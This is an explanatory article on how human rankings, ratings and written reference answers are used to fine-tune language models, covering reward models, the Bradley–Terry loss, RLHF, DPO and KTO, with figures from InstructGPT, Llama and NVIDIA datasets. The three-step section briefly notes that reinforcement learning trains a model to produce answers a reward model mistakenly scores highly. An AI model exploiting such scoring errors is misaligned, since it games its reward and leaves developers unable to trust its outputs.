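# Human preference data for fine-tuning language models: rankings, reference examples and the companies that supply them

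## What is human preference data, and where does it enter a model's training?

Human preference data records what people think of a language model's answers, such as which of two answers someone chose or how many points out of seven they gave an answer. Developers combine it with answers that people write from scratch, and use both to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that does what its user asks. This further training of an existing model is called fine-tuning. Most of the people involved are annotators, who are paid to write, compare or rate text. Users of the finished products also supply some of the data, often without thinking of it as data.

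### Why a pretrained model makes a poor assistant

A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which developers train it to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model can only continue text, though it can do so plausibly for almost any document. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, gave the right name but then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, gave the name and the dates of the president's two terms, then stopped.

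Pretrained language models handle requests less well than unfinished sentences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives examples from GPT-3, the company's pretrained model of 2020. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments, none with a frog in it. Asked what a list did in a piece of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options. Both responses would be normal continuations of the text on a worksheet. The researchers chose these prompts to show this behavior, but they did not pick among the outputs.

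Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave an everyday example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said that if someone asks GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts how a random webpage would continue. InstructGPT replied in one plain sentence about people who went to the Moon and sent back pictures.

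Making a model bigger does not fix this by itself. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and users could get better results by putting a few worked examples before their request. But it was still trained to predict text from webpages, which Ouyang and colleagues distinguish from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

### One prompt, four kinds of signal

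Take the Moon landing request again. A developer who wants better answers to it can get four rather different things from people.

An annotator can write the answer, which might say that three astronauts took a rocket to the Moon, two of them walked on it, and everyone came home safely. The prompt and this answer together make a reference example, which many papers call a demonstration. It gives the model a complete text to imitate, but writing one for a harder question takes time and skill.

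An annotator can also rank answers that a model has already produced. For example, of four answers, A is short and correct, B is correct but uses the phrase "orbital velocity", C is a lecture on gravity, and D describes the astronauts finding cheese. If the annotator ranks them A, B, C, D, the ranking contains six comparisons, one for each pair of answers. Each comparison is a judgement that one answer to a prompt is better than another. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert writes that developers rely on such judgements mainly because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The chapter also notes that the winning answer is only better than the alternatives shown. Without A, the annotator would have ranked B first despite its jargon.

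A comparison also leaves out the reason for the choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements on various models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer, presumably because the name was correct. But that answer was also longer and more cautious, and a model trained on the choice could learn to favour those qualities too.

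Annotators can instead rate each answer separately, giving perhaps 6 out of 7 to A and 1 to D. Unlike a ranking, a rating can show that even the best of four answers was poor. But according to Lambert, the common practice is to train on rankings and keep ratings as supplementary information.

The last kind of signal comes from the parent who typed the request. They might click a thumbs-down or choose between two answers shown side by side. Both are explicit user feedback, meaning judgements the user chooses to give. They might instead reply "shorter please, she's six", which is implicit user feedback, meaning behaviour from which a developer can infer that the first answer wasn't what the user wanted. The parent knows what they wanted, whereas an annotator who sees only the prompt has to guess, which Ouyang and colleagues name as a weakness of their own evaluations.

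### The three steps

The classic recipe uses reference examples first and comparisons second.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Developers continue the next-token training, but now only on reference examples. After this the model responds to a request with an answer instead of more requests.
2. **Reward model.** The fine-tuned model writes several answers to each of many prompts, and annotators rank them. Developers then train another model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, such that a wider gap between two scores means a more confident prediction that people will prefer the higher one.
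3. **Reinforcement learning.** The assistant model receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score from the reward model. An algorithm, in the early work usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), then changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. This repeats many thousands of times.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model against a reward model in this way, but people often use the term for the whole process.

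In the third step, the reward model scores the answers in place of annotators. This makes the method practical, since no team could read every answer the model produces in training, but it also trains the model to give answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score, which grows as the model's behaviour moves away from what it was after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty keeps answers close to the kind that annotators compared, where the reward model is more likely to be accurate. Developers can also collect comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the second and third steps.

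Liu and colleagues give several reasons not to stop after supervised fine-tuning: good written answers are expensive, a fixed set of them does not adapt when developers want something new, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct text to copy. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model token by token towards one particular answer. With RLHF, as Lambert explains, training works on whole answers, and the model also learns what to avoid.

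Most of these techniques predate chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between pairs of one- to two-second video clips. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 choices made in less than an hour. The researchers found consistent comparisons much easier to give than consistent scores. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those written by the original posters in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

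### InstructGPT from start to finish

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to almost anything a customer might type. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing marketplace, and Scale AI, a data vendor (a company that recruits and manages annotators and sells the finished data). In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and researchers compared the results with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement and a grade of 6, and Ouyang and colleagues describe the final selection as subjective. The researchers kept the team small so they could stay in close contact with it, partly through a shared chat room.

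The prompts used to train InstructGPT came from annotators and OpenAI's customers. Annotators wrote the first batch because few people sent plain instructions to GPT-3, which handled them badly. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT on that material and offered it to customers on a test page, with a notice that their prompts might be used for further training. Those customer prompts became the main source. Nearly half of them asked for a piece of writing, and more than 96% of the data was in English.

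| Step | Training prompts | From annotators | From customers | What annotators did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | Wrote an answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | Rated and ranked 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The first row somewhat overstates how much annotators wrote, because OpenAI made several reference examples from one annotator's instruction by varying the worked examples inside it. The second row understates how much they judged, because each ranking yields many comparisons (36 for nine answers). The reward model therefore trained on roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts. Before ranking, annotators also rated each answer overall from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it made things up or gave harmful advice.

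In the best-known result, annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but showed no improvement on tests of social bias.

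These judges were largely the people whose preferences the model had learned, so OpenAI also hired a separate group who had produced no training data. That group favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, which rules out the possibility that the model had only learned the tastes of 40 individuals. This is weaker evidence that the wider public would agree, because the second group came through the same two suppliers.

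The kind of data seems to have mattered more than the quantity. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Annotators preferred InstructGPT to either of the resulting models in nearly four out of five comparisons. The collections are weighted towards tasks that a program can score, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas.

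OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT was now the default for the company's paying developers. It suggests that fine-tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since fine-tuning used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining. Lambert finds this convincing for light fine-tuning but less so for the newest models, whose developers spend far more on the later stages of training.

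The annotators' instructions also affected the model. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT listed the factors involved without giving a definite answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they told annotators to reward humility about uncertain things. They also told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the model was evaluated by a somewhat different standard from the one used to train it.

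According to the paper, the procedure aligns GPT-3 "to the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the annotators and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". Nineteen annotators answered a voluntary survey. About three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, ahead of American. Seventeen of the 19 agreed that the pay was fair. The researchers influenced the result by writing the instructions and settling hard cases. Customers also influenced it, because their prompts were used to train the model. They had been admitted from a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees.

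Current models go through more training stages than InstructGPT did. RLHF is, in Lambert's words, "now just one piece" of a process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on answers from people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning with several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Other language models now make some of the comparisons, though outsiders do not know what proportion.

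## How does a ranking become a training signal?

The reward model learns from annotators' rankings of a few answers to score any answer. Developers usually base it on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired comparisons.

### What each format records

| Format | What the annotator records | What the training signal usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | Which is better | How much better, which nobody asked |
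| Ranking of several answers | The order of all of them | The distances between neighbours |
| Graded preference | Which is better, and by how much | The "by how much" |
| Absolute rating | The quality of each answer on a fixed scale | The rating itself, or everything in it but the order |

Graded scales differ in whether they allow a tie. Lambert describes a five-point scale with "tie" in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on assistants that has no middle and so forces a choice. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators always had to pick a winner, then rate it significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure", which is close to a tie.

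Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) did not let annotators mark ties in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, because they wanted annotators to look for small differences. Annotators chose from three strengths of preference in each direction, or marked that neither answer was valid. The researchers then averaged the three most similar judgements of each pair. After rounding, 22% of the pairs still came out at zero, a tie, and the researchers left them out of training.

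Developers can also turn ratings into comparisons, for example by pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. This loses preferences between answers with the same rating. In NVIDIA's data, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model supposes that each answer has a hidden score, and that the gap between two scores sets the odds of a person preferring one answer to the other. For a prompt x and two answers A and B:

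P(A ≻ B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

P(A ≻ B | x) is the probability that an annotator who sees x prefers A to B, and r(x, A) is the score of A as an answer to x. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Here exp(−z) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power −z. The function gives 50% at zero and approaches 100% for large positive numbers and 0% for large negative ones.

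Suppose the reward model scores the short, correct Moon answer 1.2 and the one with "orbital velocity" 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that an annotator will prefer the first answer.

The annotator then makes a choice, and the loss measures how badly the prediction did:

loss = −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

Here w is the answer the annotator chose, l is the one they rejected, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose the first answer, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If they chose the other, it is −log 0.31, or 1.17. A model that gave both answers the same score would have a loss of −log 0.5, or 0.69, either way.

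Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over all comparisons. Each comparison affects the gap between the two scores in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the outcome that did not happen. In the example, that probability is 0.31 after the expected choice and 0.69 after the surprising one, so the surprising choice has more than twice the effect.

The loss can turn yes-or-no choices into graded scores. If 69 of 100 annotators prefer the first answer, the average loss is lowest when that answer scores about 0.8 higher than the second, because a wider gap would add more loss on the 31 dissenting choices than it removed from the other 69. Most pairs get only a few judgements, though, and if a pair has just one, its loss keeps falling as the gap grows in favour of the chosen answer. The reward model therefore has to learn which pairs are close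 from choices between similar answers elsewhere in the data, and some of those choices will be mistakes.

Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by replacing its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. Liu and colleagues point out that if developers train only this new layer, the procedure is logistic regression, a standard statistical method, applied to the differences between two answers' features. Meta started its reward models from versions of the chat model so that both would have the same knowledge. A reward model that lacked some of the chat model's knowledge might give high scores to made-up facts.

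### Why only differences matter

Adding 5 to both scores in the example leaves the gap at 0.8, so the prediction and the loss do not change. Comparisons therefore cannot show whether the scores should be 1.2 and 0.4 or 6.2 and 5.4. The scores for each prompt can also shift independently, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. A reward model could score every answer about the Moon around 100 and every answer about tax around −100 and fit the data equally well.

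This is mostly harmless for the reinforcement learning step. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that two reward functions lead to the same best model if they differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt. The zero point can therefore be chosen for convenience. Ouyang and colleagues shifted InstructGPT's reward model so that the annotators' own written answers scored zero on average.

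Scores from a Bradley–Terry model, which learns from comparisons, are hard to interpret on their own. On one benchmark, NVIDIA's best such model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and each can be interpreted only against the scores of other answers to the same prompt. A model trained to predict ratings from 0 to 4 gives scores that can be read directly. Wang and colleagues recommend that type for filtering reference examples, because a developer may want to keep everything above a threshold. In practice, scores learned from comparisons can still be fairly comparable across prompts. Meta checked its reward models against people's seven-point ratings and found that the average scores rose with the ratings, although the training loss does not ensure this.

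### Ranking several answers at once

A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. OpenAI asked for rankings to save time, since reading nine answers is much quicker than reading 36 pairs.

However, the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. With nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, each answer could contribute to eight separate updates in a single pass. One pass was enough for the reward model to overfit, meaning that it fitted the training examples too closely and predicted new choices worse.

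They stopped the overfitting by training on all the pairs from a prompt together. The reward model scored each of the nine answers once, the program computed the loss for all 36 pairs from those scores, and the parameters changed once. This also saved a good deal of computation. The researchers divided the total loss by the number of pairs, so a prompt with nine answers did not count six times as much as a prompt with four.

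Meta later used a small version of the same idea in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For some prompts, annotators improved their chosen answer by editing it. That gave a three-way ranking, with the edited answer first, the original choice second and the rejected answer last.

A ranking also can't record circular preferences. An annotator who judged pairs one at a time might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but the 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine responses always agree with each other, even if the annotator's preferences don't.

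### Using the strength of a preference

The loss above is the same whether the annotator called the winner "slightly better" or "significantly better". For Llama 2, Meta tried to use this information by subtracting a margin, m, from the gap:

loss = −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l) − m)

With a margin of 1, the reward model has to score the winner a full point higher to get the same loss that equal scores would give without a margin. Larger margins make training push the two scores apart more strongly. Meta tried a small set of margins, from 0 for "negligibly better" to 1 for "significantly better", and a large set from 0 to 3. If a "significantly better" answer scores 0.8 higher than the other answer, the loss is 0.37 without a margin, 0.80 with the small set's margin of 1, and 2.31 with the large set's margin of 3.

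Adding a margin only slightly improved accuracy at predicting annotators' choices, from 62.5% without one to 63.0% with the small margin and 62.9% with the large one. Most of the improvement was on clear-cut pairs, and the large margin made the model a little worse on the closest pairs. Margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, which *Llama 2* describes as a possible problem because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to how scores are spread. For Llama 3, Meta dropped the margin after finding that it helped less as the dataset grew.

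Other teams' results are mixed. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which describes two open reward models trained on about 80,000 comparisons, tested several margin-based losses and found that plain Bradley–Terry gave the best balance across categories. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculated a preference strength for each comparison and used it to set the margin. Adding these margins improved the reward model when it trained on all the data, but did little when it trained only on the pairs with the strongest preferences.

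NVIDIA's researchers tried multiplying the loss by the strength of the preference instead, using 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better". A "much better" pair then counts as if it appeared in the data three times, but the loss doesn't require any particular gap between the two scores. This version, which they call scaled Bradley–Terry, gave them better results than a margin.

### Skipping the reward model

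RLHF is awkward to run because it involves training a second large model, and the assistant has to keep generating new answers throughout the reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from the same goal but rearranges the mathematics so that the assistant can be trained directly on the comparisons.

The model being trained gives a whole answer y the probability p(y), and the reference model gives it the probability q(y). The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the model from the end of supervised fine-tuning.

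1. RLHF looks for the model with the highest average score, minus β times a measure of how far p has moved from q. The number β sets the strength of this penalty.
2. That problem has an exact solution: p(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and raises them for high-scoring answers. Z is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is far too expensive to calculate.
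3. Solving for the score gives r(y) = β log[p(y)/q(y)] + β log Z.
4. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores. Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels.

What remains is a loss that contains no reward model:

loss = −log σ(β log[p(w)/q(w)] − β log[p(l)/q(l)])

The score is now calculated from the assistant's own probabilities. An answer scores highly if the assistant has become more likely to write it than the reference model was. At the start p and q are identical, so the gap is zero and the loss is 0.69 on every pair. To reach the gap of 0.8 from the earlier example with β at 0.1, the chosen answer has to become about 3,000 times more likely relative to the rejected one. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so in an answer of 100 tokens, making each one about 8% more likely would be enough.

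Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is larger when the model currently ranks them in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. They also show that, under mild assumptions, the rearranged form can express any pattern of preferences that an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model can.

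In their tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions. NVIDIA's later comparison on a 70-billion-parameter model was less favourable to DPO. On Arena Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers, the model scored 55.7 before any of this training. The best DPO version scored 52.9, PPO scored 58.6 and REINFORCE, an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 85.0. Wang and colleagues credit the advantage of PPO and REINFORCE to the reward model scoring new answers throughout training, whereas DPO uses only the fixed pairs in the dataset. The comparison was not quite even, because the reward model had also learned from ratings, which DPO did not use.

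Liu and colleagues conclude from recent theory that neither DPO nor training a separate reward model is always better. A separate reward model can work better when data is scarce or the assumptions about preferences are wrong. DPO is most attractive when the assistant model is flexible enough to represent people's preferences by itself.

### Learning from one good-or-bad label

DPO still needs two answers to the same prompt, but a thumbs-down applies to only one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed Kahneman–Tversky optimisation to learn from feedback on single answers. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and tend to feel losses more strongly.

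The score is again how much more likely an answer has become, r = log[p(y)/q(y)]. The method then gives each labelled answer a value, which *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) writes out as follows:

value of a good answer = λD × σ(β(r − z₀))

value of a bad answer = λU × σ(β(z₀ − r))

The reference point z₀ replaces the missing competing answer. It measures how far the model's answers in general have moved from the reference model, so a good answer adds value when its probability has risen by more than is typical, and a bad one when it has risen by less. The weights λD and λU set how much good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") examples count, so a developer with ten times as many thumbs-down as thumbs-up can raise λD to compensate. The parameter β controls how quickly the value levels off. The loss for each answer is its weight minus its value.

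To test the method, the researchers split n pairs of compared answers into 2n separate answers, each labelled good or bad. This discarded the information about which answers had been paired, but the method still matched or beat DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. Even a crude alternative, in which a simplified version of PPO received +1 for each chosen answer and −1 for each rejected one, did as well as DPO on every model except the largest. The researchers argue that the choice of loss should depend on the setting, and do not claim that theirs is always best.

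Good-or-bad labels are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons, so this result is useful to anyone whose product has a feedback button. But Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook that such alternatives to pairs are not widely used.

### Ratings or comparisons?

Formats are hard to compare fairly because public datasets usually also differ in their prompts, answers and annotators. HelpSteer2-Preference avoids most of these differences. For each prompt, annotators hired through Scale AI rated both answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then said which they preferred and how strongly. Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers removed pairs on which annotators disagreed too much, which left 6,766 for training.

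One kind of reward model learned to predict the helpfulness ratings directly, and another learned from the preferences. Both started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and were tested on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score in chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
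| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Preferences, strength as a multiplier | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then preferences with the multiplier | 93.7 |

The best versions of the two formats scored within 0.3 points of each other, while using the strength of preferences instead of ignoring it made a difference of 1.2 points. Using both formats worked best. The annotators had also written reasons for their choices, but these didn't help. Models trained to write a justification before choosing scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for similar models trained to give only the choice.

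These results don't necessarily conflict with Meta's decision to drop preference strength. NVIDIA had under 7,000 training pairs, whereas Meta had collected over 1.4 million for Llama 2 alone. With that many, a reward model can probably learn which differences are large from the pattern of choices, without recorded grades. If so, strength grades would be most useful to teams with little data, though none of these studies tested that directly.

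*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) is a newer study that examined the labels instead of the models trained on them. Thirty-three computer science students judged 720 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, with two students on each pair. The same students rated the answers singly and compared them directly, at different times and in a different order. The two students' verdicts (A, B or no preference) matched on 59% of pairs when they compared answers directly, and on 54% when the verdicts were worked out from their ratings. But they also chose opposite answers more often in direct comparisons, on 19% of pairs against 14% for ratings. The study found no evidence that comparisons are easier or less ambiguous than ratings, which had been a common argument for comparisons since Christiano and colleagues' work with simulated robots.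 The students' instructions were deliberately vague about what "quality" meant, so trained annotators with a detailed guide might do better in either format.

Developers still mostly use comparisons. NVIDIA's successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), has more than 40,000 preference judgements covering science, programming and several languages. According to Lambert, the most common practice is still to reduce any grades to a chosen and a rejected answer.

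### Do people's choices fit the model?

One strong assumption of the Bradley–Terry model is that every annotator judges by the same hidden scores. Liu and colleagues object that real annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and that ignoring this can bias the scores. A common fix gives each annotator a reliability number that multiplies the gap between the two answers' scores. With a gap of 0.8, an annotator with reliability 1 picks the better answer 69% of the time, compared with 83% for reliability 2 and 55% for reliability 0.25. This lets the reward model learn more from careful annotators. But the same person may be reliable about code and careless about poetry, so newer versions let the number vary with the type of prompt or the annotator's background. A reliability number also can't represent a disagreement between two careful people who want different things.

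The other assumption is that choices are consistent enough for the answers to be placed on a single scale of scores. If A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, the score gaps add up to 1.6, so A must beat C 83% of the time. Real preferences need not follow this rule. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. The Bradley–Terry model fits these rankings best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair.

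Individuals are not perfectly consistent either. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students reached the same verdict in both formats only 60% of the time, and reversed themselves on 12% of pairs. Lambert adds that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and involve many qualities that a reward model has to combine into one number. Meta dealt with the conflict between helpfulness and safety by training a separate reward model for each. On pairs that annotators had judged for helpfulness, the safety model predicted their choices 56% of the time, not much better than chance, while the helpfulness model did so 63% of the time.

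DPO makes the same assumptions, since its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with the scores rewritten. Liu and colleagues describe a more general approach, from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues in 2024, that uses the probability of winning instead of a hidden score. It trains a model to give answers that would often beat the reference model's, and the developer chooses how much each increase in the win rate is worth. PPO and DPO are special cases in which the value of a win rate is the logarithm of its odds. On that scale, going from 99% to 99.9% is worth as much as going from 50% to 91%. A developer who thinks near-certain wins deserve less weight can choose a different scale.

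## What do reference examples teach, and who writes them?

Before RLHF or DPO begins, a model has already learned from reference examples to answer requests.

### Inside a reference example

Suppose a parent asks, "Can I give my 10-month-old honey for a cough? Keep it short." A model drafts this answer: "Yes! Honey is a natural remedy that soothes the throat, and people have used it for thousands of years. Half a teaspoon before bed should help."

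An annotator corrects it to "No, honey isn't safe before a baby's first birthday because it can cause infant botulism, a rare but serious illness. Offer milk feeds as usual, and call a doctor if your baby is struggling to breathe or feeding poorly."

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Yes" became "No" | Honey can ease an older child's cough, but this baby is too young |
| Added the risk of botulism | The parent can see why the answer is no |
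| Cut the history of honey | The parent asked for a short answer |
| Replaced the dose with milk and warning signs | The parent still has a coughing baby to look after |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on only the prompt and the corrected answer, not on the reasons for the corrections. The model therefore has to learn habits, such as keeping to the requested length, from many answers that share them.

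Meta asked the annotators for *Llama 2* to write answers that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, and to put harmlessness first if a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. Reviewers then checked that each answer followed the prompt, fitted the earlier conversation and had no writing errors. They fixed small faults themselves, rejected answers that needed major changes, and gave the writers of those answers feedback.

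### Training on the answer

In training, the model reads the prompt and predicts the answer one token at a time. At each step it sees the annotator's words so far, and the loss depends on how likely it thought the annotator's next token was:

loss = −(1/T) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to y_T are the T tokens of the answer, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token the annotator used. Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 20% after the honey question, then gives the full stop 90%. Before averaging, "No" adds 1.61 to the loss and the full stop adds 0.11. Training pushes each token up in proportion to the total probability the model gave the alternatives, so it pushes "No" eight times as hard as the full stop. The last token in the answer is a special end marker, which is how the model learns to stop.

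Fine-tuning on reference examples uses the same loss as pretraining, according to the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, the online edition of Lambert's textbook. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, is typically 10 to 100 times smaller, partly because the dataset is small and the model is already strong.

Developers usually leave the prompt out of the loss. The model still uses the prompt to predict the answer, but it isn't trained to predict the prompt itself, because an assistant doesn't need to write users' questions. Long prompts could also make up much of the loss. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that its fine-tuning examples averaged 536 tokens of earlier conversation and 310 tokens of final answer. If every token counted equally, nearly two thirds of the loss would come from the earlier conversation. When a conversation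 has several turns, developers can train on all of the assistant's answers or only the last one.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, adds that the fixed markers around each message could dominate the loss on short answers if they were included in it. He considers it reasonable to compute the loss over the whole text when the model should be able to produce all of it, such as both sides of a conversation.

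Ouyang and colleagues trained a model on their reference examples 16 times over. After the first pass, its loss rose on examples it had not trained on, meaning it got worse at predicting those answers, yet people's ratings of its own answers kept improving. A lower loss therefore doesn't always mean better answers, probably because an annotator's answer is only one of many good ones, and a model can write well without predicting that wording.

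### What imitation leaves out

A reference example shows the model one good answer, but doesn't show which other answers are bad. Suppose the question is whether babies can eat honey, and the reference answer begins with "No". The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making "No" more likely makes the dangerous "Yes" less likely, but also lowers "Babies" and "Honey", either of which could begin a good answer. A comparison between a draft and its corrected version gives the model more specific information about what to avoid.

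The loss also gives every token equal weight, so "No" counts no more than any other token in the corrected answer, even though it is the most important word. An annotator comparing two complete answers can reject one because of a single wrong word.

Training on comparisons, by contrast, can make a model less likely to give the chosen answer. DPO's loss depends on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, which can grow even while both become less likely. For Llama 3, Meta therefore added the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen answer to DPO's loss, with a weight of 0.2, partly to keep that answer's probability from falling.

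Judging an answer is also usually easier than writing one. According to *Llama 2*, a model that imitates written answers can learn to write only as well as the best annotators, and it also copies the careless answers in the dataset. With comparisons, the model can try answers that no annotator would have written, and people can still judge whether they are better.

Meta's main evidence is a chart in which the worst answers gradually disappear over successive versions of the model. This is rather weak evidence, because the chart shows reward-model scores and the later versions were trained to raise such scores. In a more direct test by Ouyang and colleagues, annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a model of the same size trained only on reference examples. But InstructGPT was also trained on many more prompts, so training on comparisons may not explain all of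 its advantage.

Judging still takes knowledge. An annotator who had never heard of infant botulism might well prefer the friendly draft about honey.

### How many examples are enough?

In 2023, two projects found that a small set of careful examples could work better than a much larger one. In one of them, *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on exactly 1,000 examples, without any comparisons between answers. The researchers wrote 200 of the answers in a uniform, helpful tone. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. For Stack Exchange, they kept only well-rated answers of a suitable length and removed those in the first person, since an assistant shouldn't describe a person's belongings as its own.

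Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of comparisons with an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% with Google's Bard and 43% with GPT-4. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

To find out why, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade its answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange data for quality and style raised the average grade by about half a point. Varied Stack Exchange questions also worked better than wikiHow articles, whose prompts all asked how to do something. But using up to 16 times as many examples didn't improve the answers. The researchers concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use, which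 they called the superficial alignment hypothesis.

A few examples can have a large effect. Researchers first trained LIMA only on single-turn conversations, and 15 of its 42 replies failed across ten test conversations. After they added 30 multi-turn conversations to its training data, only 1 of 46 replies failed.

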